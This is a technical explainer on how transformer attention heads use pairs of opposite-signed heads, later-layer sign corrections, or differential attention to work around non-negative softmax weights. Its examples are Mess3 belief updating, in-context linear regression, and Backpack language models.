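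To test these relations, Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a residual stream 64 wide and an MLP 256 wide, each on about 15 million tokens. They recorded the activations for all 88,572 possible sequences of up to ten tokens. At $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the attention weights decayed with distance at nearly the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weight from the second position to the first was much larger than the weights from later positions to their immediate predecessors, and the first value vector was correspondingly shorter, as in the table.

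The embeddings lay near the centre of the triangle and along the same lines as the values, as the equations also require. But at the first two positions they pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. This may be because the standard design adds a position vector to a token vector, which makes the difference between the embeddings of 0 and 1 the same at every position. The network would then be unable to reverse the embeddings' direction at the first two positions alone.

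Not all of these results were strictly predictions. Piotrowski and colleagues had already seen weights close to $0.55^n$ in trained networks when they assumed that the head performs the constrained update, so the decay rate helped suggest the theory. The relations between attention, values and embeddings are a better test of the assumption because they followed from it.

### Two heads for an alternating influence

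Above $x=\tfrac13$ the factor $1-3x$ is negative. At $x=0.45$ the source stays in its state with probability only 0.1 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.45. A 0 is then evidence that the source is in state 1 now, and therefore evidence that it will be somewhere else at the next step. With $\alpha=0.6$, a single 0 puts the probability of state 1 at 0.6. One step later it is 0.24, below the average of 0.333. After another step it is 0.366, slightly above average, and then 0.322. The factor is −0.35, and its powers alternate in sign:

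| Steps back | Influence at $x=0.15$ | Influence at $x=0.45$ | Source of the influence at $x=0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Embedding and self-attention |
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.35 | Odd-step head |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.12 | Even-step head |
| 3 | 0.17 | −0.04 | Odd-step head |
| 4 | 0.09 | +0.02 | Even-step head |

One head cannot produce the third column. The value of a 0 must point away from state 1's corner to lower that state's probability one step later. Two steps later, the same value must raise that probability, but a positive attention weight cannot reverse the value's direction. With this value, the head can at best give the token almost no weight at even distances, which loses that part of the token's influence.

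The last column of the table is the solution that Piotrowski and colleagues derive for two heads. One head attends to tokens an even number of steps back, and its values point along the correction. The other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back, and its values point the opposite way. Writing $n=d-s$ for the number of steps,

$$A^{\text{even}}_{d,s}\,v^{\text{even}}_s=+|1-3x|^{n}\,u_{z_s},\qquad A^{\text{odd}}_{d,s}\,v^{\text{odd}}_s=-|1-3x|^{n}\,u_{z_s},$$

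where the first equation applies to even $n$ and the second to odd $n$. Within each head, the weights fall by the square of the factor, 0.1225, every two steps. Neither head needs a negative weight, because the minus sign is now in the value vectors of the odd-step head.

Each head again puts its spare weight on the current token. Suppose the values are exactly $-u$ in the odd-step head and $+u$ in the even-step head. Far into a sequence at $x=0.45$, the odd-step head places about 0.40 of its weight on earlier tokens and 0.60 on the current one, which adds $-0.60u$. The even-step head places 0.14 on earlier tokens and 0.86 on the current one, which adds $+0.86u$. Together the heads supply $0.26u$ of the current token's correction, so the embedding has to supply the other $0.74u$.

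In the trained two-head networks, the two heads' values for each token pointed to opposite sides of the triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues averaged each head's attention over all sequences, multiplied it by the length of that head's values, and subtracted one result from the other. This gave the alternating pattern predicted from the eigenvalue. The even and odd split does not have to be perfect, since only the difference between the two results affects the sum. Softmax could not produce a perfect split because it never gives a weight of exactly zero.

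At $x=0.5$, where the factor is −0.5, a one-head network learned a visibly wrong geometry, while a network with two heads in the same layer learned one close to the true geometry. For $x$ above one third, one-head networks also made predictions further from the optimal probabilities. Piotrowski and colleagues varied the number of heads and layers across settings of $x$ and $\alpha$, and found that one layer with two heads performed well in every setting.

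A second head adds parameters as well as a second sign, so better performance alone would be weak evidence that the sign was the obstacle. The two heads also took on opposite signs, and their difference followed the powers of the eigenvalue. This is stronger evidence, because extra capacity alone would not be expected to produce that arrangement. One head with non-negative weights cannot compute this particular sum, but a network might get around that limit in other ways, so the argument does not prove that every network needs two heads for this task.

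Piotrowski and colleagues note that the detailed correspondence no longer holds when the first layer has many heads. The equations fix only the total of the heads' contributions, which many heads can divide in many ways. A researcher could then find the right total in the residual stream without being able to say what any one head should look like. The constrained update also does not carry over to RRXOR.

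### From the sum to the belief

After attention, the residual stream contains an approximation to the belief, which the MLP has to correct without access to the tokens. It has to turn a sum of 0.926 for state 1 into a belief of 0.818, and 0.347 into 0.316. Piotrowski and colleagues found a fractal resembling the constrained update before the MLP and a different one resembling the exact belief geometry after it. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most without using the calculated beliefs. This makes the fractals less likely to be artifacts of the fitting method than if they had used a regression.

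They derived a formula for attention but not for the MLP, whose operation they describe as a smooth warping that stretches some regions and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart. The account therefore predicts this network's steps in detail up to the MLP, and only the result after that.

The match before the MLP is closest when $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.6, and it worsens gradually outside that range. Simplex also describes the theory as working well but not perfectly. Piotrowski and colleagues leave the cause open, but the arithmetic suggests one. At $\alpha=\tfrac13$ every state emits all three tokens equally often, so a token carries no information about the state. Near that value each correction is small, and the constrained update is almost the same as Bayes' rule. Further away, the two differ more. At $\alpha=0.8$ and $x=0.15$, after two zeros in a row, the constrained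 update gives state 1 a "probability" of 1.06 and the other states slightly negative ones. In such cases, a head that departs from the sum may help the network predict better.

The activations also varied in directions the theory does not cover. At $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, two principal components accounted for 89% of the variation after attention, and a third raised this to 99%. At $x=0.5$ and the same $\alpha$, three components accounted for only 89%. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the alternating influence may be responsible.

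The constrained update describes only the first attention layer. The published version of the paper extends the analysis to networks with more layers, and Piotrowski and colleagues report that later layers refine the first layer's representation. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer with 2.68 million parameters trained on sequences of 20 tokens from hidden Markov models. The entropy of its output (a measure of how uncertain it is) differed from that of exact Bayesian updating by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 tokens and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. The paper takes this smooth rise as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. But entropy is a single number computed from the output, so a sufficiently accurate parallel mechanism would match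 it too. The result does show that a whole network can predict almost optimally despite the limits on a single head.

An almost optimal solution may still differ from the exact one, however long the model is trained. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps each, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error in reading the exact beliefs from the last layer's activations fell steadily, as did the prediction error. In a further run of 100 million steps, the error in reading the beliefs eventually rose and then seemed to level off.

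A finite transformer cannot represent the exact beliefs, so training may be approaching a nearby arrangement that it can represent. If training passes close to the exact beliefs on the way, the measured error first falls, then rises, and finally settles at the distance between that arrangement and the exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts worked out this explanation after seeing the error start to rise at about 50 million steps, and used it to predict the levelling off before it appeared. However, a simplified version of the model does not fit the measured curve, so the prediction has held up better qualitatively than quantitatively.

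## Positive and negative heads in in-context regression

Two heads with opposite signs, like those in the Mess3 networks, also appear when the data have no hidden states and no order. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained small attention models to predict a number from examples in the prompt, then worked out from the learned weights which algorithm the models used.

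### The task

Each prompt contains 40 examples. An example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a list of five numbers and $y$ is one number. The same linear rule produces every $y$ in a prompt:

$$y = \beta\cdot x + \varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ holds five coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance 0.1. The prompt ends with a new input $x_q$, and the model must predict its $y$. Every prompt has a new $\beta$, so the model cannot memorise the rule and has to infer it from the examples. The inputs and coefficients come from normal distributions centred on zero, scaled so that $\beta\cdot x$ has variance 1. A model that always answered zero would therefore have a mean squared error of 1.1.

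The model is a single softmax attention layer without an MLP, normalisation or position information. Each token is an $x$ with its $y$ attached, and the last token has a zero in place of the missing $y$. The last position attends to the 40 examples but not to itself, so all of its attention weight has to go to the examples. In the Mess3 networks, a head could put spare weight on the current token.

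### What training produces

Training started from random weights and ran for 500,000 steps. Whatever the number of heads, the matrices settled early into the same simple form. The QK circuit became diagonal with equal entries, so the score of example $\ell$ is a number $\omega$ times the dot product $x_\ell\cdot x_q$. The OV circuit kept one useful entry, $\mu$, which multiplies $y_\ell$. With $L$ examples, head $h$ adds

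$$\mu_h\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{e^{\omega_h\,x_\ell\cdot x_q}}{\sum_{j} e^{\omega_h\,x_j\cdot x_q}}\;y_\ell$$

to the prediction. This is a weighted average of the $y$ values, multiplied by $\mu_h$.

In each head, $\omega$ and $\mu$ had the same sign. A positive head attends most to examples whose inputs point the same way as $x_q$, and adds their average $y$. A negative head attends most to examples whose inputs point the opposite way, and subtracts their average $y$. Both are useful because the rule is linear. If an input opposite to $x_q$ has a $y$ of −2, then $x_q$ should have a $y$ of about +2.

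In the two-head model, one head had an $\omega$ of about 0.13 and a $\mu$ of about 3.5, and the other had an $\omega$ of about −0.13 and a $\mu$ of about −3.5. A four-head model had one positive head, two negative heads, and a fourth head whose matrices shrank to almost zero. The positive head again had a $\mu$ of about 3.5, and the $\mu$ values of the two negative heads added up to about −3.5, so this model made the same predictions as the two-head model. A one-head model learned quite different values, 0.52 for $\omega$ and 1.42 for $\mu$.

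### Subtracting one average from another

When $\omega$ is small, all the scores are close to zero and the softmax weights are close to $1/L$. Since $e^z\approx 1+z$ for small $z$, a positive head with $\omega=\gamma$ gives example $\ell$ a weight of about

$$\frac1L\Big(1+\gamma\,(x_\ell-\bar x)\cdot x_q\Big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the example inputs. The subtraction of $\bar x$ comes from the softmax denominator. The head's average of the $y$ values is then

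$$\bar y+\frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell-\bar x)\cdot x_q.$$

A negative head has $-\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$, so its average is $\bar y$ minus the same sum. The mean $\bar y$ says almost nothing about $x_q$, and it cancels when the model subtracts one average from the other. Multiplying the difference by $\mu$ leaves

$$\hat y_q\approx\frac{2\mu\gamma}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell-\bar x)\cdot x_q.$$

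This is the prediction from one step of gradient descent, which improves a guess by moving it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose we guess that all the coefficients are zero and take one step of size $\eta$ on the squared error over the examples. The new guess is $\frac{\eta}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell(x_\ell-\bar x)$, and its dot product with $x_q$ is the formula above with $\eta=2\mu\gamma$. He et al. call the step "debiased" because it uses inputs with their mean removed. The model's weights do not change while it makes this prediction.

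For a small example, let $x$ be a single number and the rule be $y=3x$. The prompt contains (2, 6) and (0, 0), and the new input is −1, so the correct answer is −3. Take $\omega=\pm0.1$ and $\mu=\pm5$.

| | Example (2, 6) | Example (0, 0) | Average of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with the new input | −2 | 0 | – |
| Weight in the positive head | 0.450 | 0.550 | 2.701 |
| Weight in the negative head | 0.550 | 0.450 | 3.299 |

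Both averages are close to the plain mean of 3. The prediction is 5 × (2.701 − 3.299) = −2.99. The positive head alone could not produce a negative number from these examples, because it averages 6 and 0 with positive weights.

Gradient descent gives almost the same answer. With their mean removed, the inputs are 1 and −1, so a step of size 1 gives a slope of (6 × 1 + 0 × (−1))/2 = 3 and a prediction of −3. The slope is exactly right only because these centred inputs have an average square of 1. The approximation holds only when the scores are small. With $\omega=\pm1$ and $\mu=\pm0.5$, the step size is still 1, but the two heads predict −2.28.

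### Why the weights settle there

He and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the model's mean squared error, which can be written as

$$\sigma^2+\Big(1-\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2+\frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{d^k}{k!}\Big(\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h^k\Big)^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $d$ is the number of entries in $x$. Each feature of the trained weights makes part of this expression smaller. The term with $k=0$ is the squared sum of the $\mu$ values, and it measures how much of $\bar y$ is left in the prediction. It vanishes when they sum to zero. If the $\omega$ values also have equal size, the terms for all other even $k$ vanish too. The odd terms from $k=3$ upwards shrink as $\omega$ gets smaller and $\mu$ grows to compensate. What remains depends only on the step size, and is smallest when

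$$\eta=\frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)\,d/L}=0.879.$$

The trained two-head model had a step size of 0.887.

A single head cannot remove the $k=0$ term, which for one head is $\mu^2$. A smaller $\omega$ would bring the head closer to gradient descent, but the head would then need a larger $\mu$, which would increase the mean's contribution. According to the formula, the best compromise is $\omega=1/\sqrt d$, or 0.45 for $d=5$, fairly close to the learned 0.52.

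With two heads, the approximate error keeps falling as $\omega$ approaches zero and $\mu$ approaches infinity. In the experiments, $\omega$ first grew, then shrank, while $\mu$ kept growing. Their final values depend on details such as the learning rate and the number of steps, so 0.13 has no special meaning. The theory constrains the product of $\omega$ and $\mu$ much more tightly than either value alone. The proof that this solution is best covers only the approximate error, and only models whose heads already have the simple form with $\omega$ values of equal size. The evidence that training finds this form from random weights is mainly experimental, supported by an analysis of the gradients.

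### How much a second head helps

Models with two, three and four heads had almost identical errors, all lower than the one-head model's. This is good evidence that the second head helps by supplying the opposite sign. If extra capacity were the reason, a third and a fourth head should have helped too.

For the trained setting, the approximate formula gives an error of about 0.37 with one head and 0.22 with two or more. The Bayes optimum, the lowest average error any method can achieve, is about 0.114 according to a formula for very large $d$ and $L$. Noise contributes 0.1 to each of these errors. He and colleagues describe the learned model as nearly Bayes optimal up to a proportional factor. With two or more heads, that factor is almost two for the total error and more than eight for the part above the noise. The optimal method, ridge regression, also corrects for chance correlations among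 the inputs in the prompt, which a single gradient step does not do.

Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, had already noted that a single head's attention weights are all non-negative, while a combination of heads can give some examples negative weight. They proved that two heads can reach a lower error than the best single head. In their trained models, with noiseless data and a 128-dimensional embedding, the error fell from 0.166 with one head to 0.0058 with eight and 0.0024 with sixteen. It rose again to 0.0125 with 128 heads, when each head had only one dimension. The two results do not directly conflict, because the set-up differs in several ways from that of He and colleagues, who gave every head full-sized matrices and put no embedding layer before the attention.

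### Longer prompts and linear attention

Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights, without a softmax, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to one. This lets a single head carry out the gradient step. He et al. show that twice as many softmax heads can approximate any set of linear heads, provided the token vectors average to about zero.

Both kinds of model were trained on prompts with 40 examples and tested on prompts with 10 to 100. The softmax models kept improving as the prompts grew, but the linear model got worse beyond 40 examples. A linear head adds up one term per example and multiplies the sum by a constant suited to 40 examples. With 100 examples, the sum and the prediction are both about 2.5 times as large as with 40. Softmax instead divides by a total that grows with the prompt. This normalisation leaves an unwanted mean in each head, but it also lets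 the pair of heads work at other prompt lengths.

A linear head that divides by the actual number of examples would not have this problem. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares single-layer softmax models with a normalised linear version and finds that the linear version consistently does better, though its margin narrows as prompts get longer. The softmax advantage that He and colleagues report therefore seems to depend on the fixed divisor.

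### Which limit calls for a pair

The gradient step needs weights proportional to $(x_\ell-\bar x)\cdot x_q$. Some of these are negative, and they sum to zero over the whole prompt. A softmax head can't meet either requirement because its weights are positive and sum to one. Two experiments help separate these two constraints.

He and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with other functions but still divided by the sum. The table gives the values that two-head models learned. The step size is twice the product of $\omega$, $\mu$ and the function's slope at zero.

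| Function | Size of $\omega$ | Size of $\mu$ | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^x$ (softmax) | 0.127 | 3.50 | 0.887 |
| $1+\tanh x$ | 0.150 | 3.34 | 1.004 |
| $1+0.5x$ | 0.368 | 2.40 | 0.881 |
| $1+x$ | 0.198 | 2.22 | 0.879 |
| $(1+0.5x)^2$ | 0.288 | 1.76 | 1.012 |
| $(1+x)^2$ | 0.145 | 1.74 | 1.013 |

Every model learned one positive and one negative head, and its error closely followed that of gradient descent. The step sizes for $1+0.5x$ and $1+x$ almost exactly matched the predicted 0.879. Those for the tanh and squared functions were about 15% higher, probably because the simple slope overstates how strongly these functions respond to the scores that occur.

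The function $1+x$ is negative when $x$ is below −1, so these models could have negative attention weights. They still learned a pair of positive and negative heads because, when the weights sum to one and the scores are small, $\bar y$ remains in the head's output whatever the signs of the weights.

The other experiment removes the sum and keeps the sign. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) studies models that learn to reproduce a teacher algorithm's updates from the prompt. With ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero, two heads can match a linear head exactly because

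$$\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)=x.$$

In training, a model with one ReLU head levelled off well below the teacher's performance, while one with two heads started more slowly but reached it. Together, the experiments suggest that either limit is enough to make a second head valuable, so the positive and negative heads in the regression models can't be attributed to non-negative weights alone.

When He and colleagues made neighbouring entries of $x$ correlated, the two heads still had opposite signs and the OV circuits hardly changed, but the QK circuits were no longer multiples of the identity matrix. They came close to the inverse of a slightly adjusted covariance matrix, and this inverse compensates for the correlations when a head compares two inputs. The team conjectures that training drives the QK circuits towards this inverse but has not proved it.

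### Two tasks and three heads

A prompt can also pose several regression tasks at once, with one $y$ per task. In He and colleagues' experiment, $x$ had six entries. The answer to task 1 depended on entries 1 to 4, and the answer to task 2 on entries 3 to 6. These sets were the same in every prompt, so the model could store them in its weights.

With four heads, each task got its own positive and negative head, and each pair ignored the two entries that did not matter for its task. The team expects the same arrangement for $N$ tasks whenever there are at least $2N$ heads. With two heads, a single pair served both tasks and gave slightly more weight to the shared entries, about 0.13 compared with 0.12. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues had found a different arrangement, in which one head comes to dominate each task. Their proof assumes specially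 chosen starting weights, and tasks that share no inputs, so the number of heads alone does not determine how a model divides tasks among its heads.

With three heads there are too few for two separate pairs. In the run that He and colleagues describe, all three heads contributed to both tasks. One was positive, one was negative, and the third was negative for task 1 and positive for task 2. These simplified numbers have the same pattern:

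| | $\omega$ for entries 1–2 | $\omega$ for entries 3–4 | $\omega$ for entries 5–6 | $\mu$ for task 1 | $\mu$ for task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.33 | −6.67 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Head 3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −3.33 | 3.33 |

Apart from rounding, the $\mu$ values for each task sum to zero, so the mean cancels as before. An entry's effect on a task is the sum of $\omega \times \mu$ over the heads. For task 1 and entry 1, this gives 0.1 × 6.67 + (−0.1) × (−3.33) = 1. For task 1 and entry 5, heads 1 and 3 contribute 0.33 and −0.33, which cancel. Entries 1 and 2 likewise have no effect on task 2. The three heads thus carry out two separate gradient steps, each on the correct inputs.

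No head in this model has a function that makes sense by itself. If we removed head 3, the output for task 1 would start to depend on entries 5 and 6, depend a third less on entries 1 and 2, and include a multiple of the mean. The model is a small, fully worked example of attention superposition, in which several computations share the same heads. Researchers have proposed that this also happens in language models.

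The algebra also suggests that $N+1$ heads are enough to give $N$ tasks independent patterns of responses. Because the $\mu$ values for each task must sum to zero, two heads can produce only one pattern, which two tasks would have to share, while three heads allow two independent patterns. He and colleagues expect superposition whenever there are more than two heads but fewer than $2N$, though they tested only two tasks with three heads, where the learned pattern varied from run to run.

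## When non-negative weights limit a transformer and when they do not

In the Mess3 and regression models, pairs of heads with opposite signs made up for attention weights that cannot be negative. Not every computation involving subtraction has to be split across heads this way. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *ZeroS* that a single softmax attention layer cannot express a difference between as few as two tokens. That is true of one head whose output goes straight to the prediction, but in a full transformer, value vectors can carry a minus sign, two heads can cancel each other, and a later layer can correct the sign of a head's output.

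### Subtracting with positive weights

If a text mentions David and Chris and then continues "David gave a ring to", the next word should be "Chris". A single attention head can help by ruling out "David". Its QK circuit directs most of the attention to "David", and its OV circuit lowers the logit of whichever name the head attends to. The negative sign comes from the OV matrices, so the attention weights can all stay positive. However, any attention to "Chris" also lowers the logit of "Chris", though by less. This method works when a source token's effect should have the same sign at every destination.

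If a source has to push both ways, two heads can share the work. Give them the same values but opposite output matrices, and let their attention patterns be $A$ and $B$. Their joint update is

$$\sum_{s\le d}(A_{d,s}-B_{d,s})\,v_s,$$

and the difference in brackets can have either sign. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Transformer V2*, point out that an ordinary transformer could learn this, but they assume that training rarely finds it, because two sets of parameters would have to converge to exact negatives of each other. The regression models did find it from random starting weights, but they had only a few heads and one simple task, so the assumption could still hold for language models.

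### One head for an alternating influence

Correcting the sign in a later layer is less obvious, and Mess3 at $x=0.45$ is a good place to try it. A token's influence there changes by a factor of −0.35 per step, so its sign alternates. This factor splits into three parts:

$$(-0.35)^{d-s}=(-1)^d\cdot(-1)^s\cdot 0.35^{\,d-s}.$$

The last part is always positive, so it can be an attention pattern. The middle part depends only on the source, so it can go into the value. If $u$ is the token's correction to the belief, the value becomes $+u$ at even positions and $-u$ at odd ones. The first part depends only on the destination, and the MLP can supply it. The following table traces two tokens, at positions 1 and 2, in units of each token's own $u$.

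| Destination | Head's output for token 1 | Head's output for token 2 | MLP multiplies by | Result for token 1 | Result for token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | – | −1 | +1 | – |
| 2 | −0.35 | +1 | +1 | −0.35 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.12 | +0.35 | −1 | +0.12 | −0.35 |
| 4 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +1 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

The last two columns are the alternating influence that the belief update requires. The MLP needs very little for this. If $h$ is one coordinate of the head's output, the MLP has to add $-2h$ to the residual stream at odd positions and nothing at even ones. Leaving normalisation aside, two ReLU units can do it by computing

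$$-2\big[\text{ReLU}(h-m)-\text{ReLU}(-h-m)\big],$$

where $m$ is zero at odd positions and larger than any possible $|h|$ at even ones. The belief triangle has two dimensions, so four units are enough.

This construction breaks an assumption in the argument for two heads. Piotrowski and colleagues assume that one fixed linear map turns the residual stream after attention into the constrained belief at every position. Here the map changes sign at each position, so the triangle appears reversed at every odd position, and anyone who fitted a single map to all positions would miss the triangle.

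The one-head networks that Piotrowski and colleagues trained nevertheless did worse than the two-head networks when $x$ was above one third. This may be partly because the one-head networks' embeddings add a position vector to a token vector, so, normalisation aside, changing the position cannot reverse the values of all three tokens at once. The parity solution would become possible with a separate embedding for every combination of token and position, or with an earlier MLP that combined the two. These networks could not represent the parity solution, so their poor result does not show that training missed a solution that was available.

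A one-head transformer could in principle have used a messier solution. The head would keep the pattern $0.35^{d-s}$ and give each token the same value at every position. Every possible past would then produce a different point in the triangle, because three copies of the triangle, each scaled by 0.35 and placed in its corners, do not overlap. A large enough MLP could map each point to the correct belief. Positive weights therefore do not rule out a one-head solution for Mess3, but they make it much more awkward than a two-head one.

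### Building the subtraction in

Some designers give each head signed weights from the start. *Differential Transformer* (2024) has every head compute two softmax patterns, from separate queries and keys, and subtract one from the other:

$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right)-\lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Both patterns weight the same values, and $\lambda$ is a learned number. If both patterns spread a little attention over irrelevant text, the subtraction removes it.

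With 1.4 billion parameters, this design had a validation loss of 3.062, compared with 3.087 for a standard transformer, which reduces perplexity by 2.5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Loss falls slowly as models grow, so a standard model can need many more parameters to make up even a small difference. According to the fitted curves, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matches a standard one with 11 billion. The advantage was larger when models had to find facts in a long text. When the text contained six planted facts and the prompt asked for two of them, accuracy was 85%, compared with 55% for the standard model.

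Ye and colleagues report a similar loss difference of 0.02 to 0.03 for their revised version after a trillion training tokens. A standard transformer still had a higher loss when they gave it one and a half times as many heads to match the number of parameters. Built-in subtraction thus seems to help a standard transformer in a way that extra heads don't.

The gain may also have a source other than negative weights. The weights of a differential head sum to $1-\lambda$ instead of one, so the head can make its output very small, which Ye and colleagues consider particularly important for stable training. To find out where the gain comes from, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained their own differential model with 0.4 billion parameters in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*. In most layers its attention was less sparse than standard attention, with fewer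 weights close to zero, which does not fit the simple explanation that differential attention removes noise. Many of the weights were negative, and Kong and colleagues credit the gain to these weights, to less duplication among heads, and to smoother training. Much of the smoothness disappeared when $\lambda$ was not learnable.

They also propose a method called DEX, which keeps the softmax weights positive and subtracts a learned linear function of the head's output $O$:

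$$O'=O-\lambda\,O\,W_D=O\,(I-\lambda W_D).$$

The next step multiplies $O'$ by the output matrix, so the factor $(I-\lambda W_D)$ can be merged into that matrix, leaving an ordinary softmax head. A standard transformer can therefore already represent anything DEX can, and any benefit must come from how DEX changes training.

Across eleven benchmarks, the standard model averaged 42.4, the differential model 42.9, and a model trained with DEX from the start 42.8. These differences may be noise, since the differential model scored 5 points higher than the standard one on one benchmark and 6.5 points lower on another. If they are real, a model of this size can get most of the gain without signed weights.

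Cog Attention, another 2024 design, gets negative weights from a single attention pattern. It applies softmax to the absolute values of the query-key products and then restores each product's sign. One head can then lower "David" and raise "Chris", because the QK circuit now determines whether the head deletes or copies each token.

### A model that cannot work around the limit

To see what positive weights cost by themselves, one needs a model in which the usual ways round them are closed. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, studied one. A Backpack model stores several fixed vectors, called senses, for each token in its vocabulary. A transformer reads the text, but its only job is to set the weights with which the model adds up the senses of all the tokens so far:

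$$o_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{j\le i}A^{\ell}_{ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell.$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the token at position $j$, and each of the $k$ senses has its own head. The sum $o_i$ goes straight to the unembedding, so we can read off exactly how much each sense contributed to each logit. For the same reason, no later layer can reverse a sign, and context cannot change a sense vector. The model can therefore offset one sense head's contribution only with another's.

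With one sense per token, even that is impossible, and Skianis and colleagues prove how large the resulting error is. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose the output must be $u$ when the first token appears alone and $v$ when the second does. A lone token has weight 1, so the sense vectors must be $u$ and $v$. Now suppose the output for the two tokens together must be $1.5u-0.5v$. Softmax can reach only the line segment between $u$ and $v$. The closest point on it is $u$, which leaves a squared error of $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$.

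A differential head with $\lambda=\tfrac13$ gives a lone token a weight of ⅔, so the sense vectors become $1.5u$ and $1.5v$. If its positive pattern attends to the first token and its negative pattern to the second, the head outputs the target, $1.5u-\tfrac13(1.5v)$. For a general target $(1+s)u-sv$, the softmax error is at least $2s^2$, but a differential head can remove the error if $s/(1+s)\le\lambda<1$.

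The proof no longer applies when each token has two senses, because single tokens then fix only the sum of their senses. The first token can have the senses $1.5u$ and $-0.5u$, and the second $1.5v$ and $-0.5v$. One head attends to the first token and the other to the second, which again gives $1.5u-0.5v$. Skianis and colleagues did not prove how quickly the gap closes as senses are added, but they measured it on a version of this task with six tokens:

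| Sense heads | Squared error, softmax | Squared error, differential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

With one head, the error is below 0.5 because the trained model loses some accuracy on single tokens in exchange for reducing it. With two heads, the cancelling solution exists, but training did not find it. This supports Ye and colleagues' suspicion that opposed heads can be hard to learn, and suggests that spare heads make learning them easier.

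### The effect on language modelling

Skianis and colleagues then trained Backpack models of about 70 million parameters, with 16 senses per token, on Wikipedia text. Signed weights reduced perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52, averaged over three runs, and this difference was much larger than the variation between runs. In an ordinary transformer of the same size, differential attention reduced perplexity only from 21.09 to 21.00. With one run of each, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Skianis and colleagues had expected this contrast because an ordinary head can already subtract through its value and output matrices.

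Differential weights also add a second attention pattern and change what the weights sum to. To separate these effects, Skianis and colleagues tried other rules for weighting the senses:

| Rule for the sense weights | Negative weights? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 24.60 |
| Two softmax patterns added | No | 24.30 |
| One softmax pattern with a learned scale | No | 24.51 |
| Differential, with $\lambda$ fixed at zero | No | 24.55 |
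| Cog Attention | Yes | 24.72 |
| Differential | Yes | 23.52 |

The second pattern alone gives about a quarter of the improvement, and the learned scale gives less than a tenth. Most of the gain appears only when the model can subtract. But Cog Attention did no better than softmax even though 39% of its total weight was negative, so it also matters how a design produces negative weights. When Skianis and colleagues removed all constraints and used the raw scores as weights, perplexity rose to 26.67.

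The proof does not fully explain these results. In the six-token task, the advantage of signed weights disappeared by 16 sense heads, yet the language model with 16 senses clearly benefited from them. In shorter training runs, signed weights reduced perplexity by 3.8% with 4 senses, 5.0% with 16 and 3.4% with 64, so the benefit did not steadily shrink as senses were added. Each sense has to do much more on real text than in the toy task, and solutions that cancel may also be harder to find when training on real text.

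A model with negative weights can subtract a word's irrelevant sense. When "bank" appeared in a financial context, the weight on its river sense went from −0.10 to −0.50, compared with 0.07 to 0.06 in the softmax model. This is not the main use of subtraction, however. When Skianis and colleagues removed the negative weights from a trained model, the damage was slightly smaller after words with many meanings than after words with one. The removal raised perplexity from 23.5 to 350, but a model trained without negative weights is only about 1 point worse than the original, so the trained model had come to depend on subtraction for a task that can be done almost as well without it.

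Non-negative weights limit a transformer most when it has to add a fixed vector in some cases and subtract it in others, few heads are available to cancel one another, and no later computation can change the sign. *FAAST* (2026) reports a severe case outside language modelling. It uses linear attention to retrieve stored examples for image classification, and its accuracy was close to chance when all the weights were non-negative. Subtracting the average weight, which makes some weights negative, improved accuracy substantially.

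A large language model has many heads and layers, so banning negative weights should only slightly limit what it can represent. Even in Backpacks, the benefit of signed weights fell from 4.4% at 70 million parameters to 2.5% at 350 million, although the larger models also used different training data. The gains from differential attention in ordinary transformers are harder to attribute to negative weights, because differential attention also removes the requirement that each head's weights sum to one.

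## Attention weights that sum to one and the attention sink

Many heads are useful at only some positions. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head can't set them all to zero at the other positions and needs another way to contribute nothing there.

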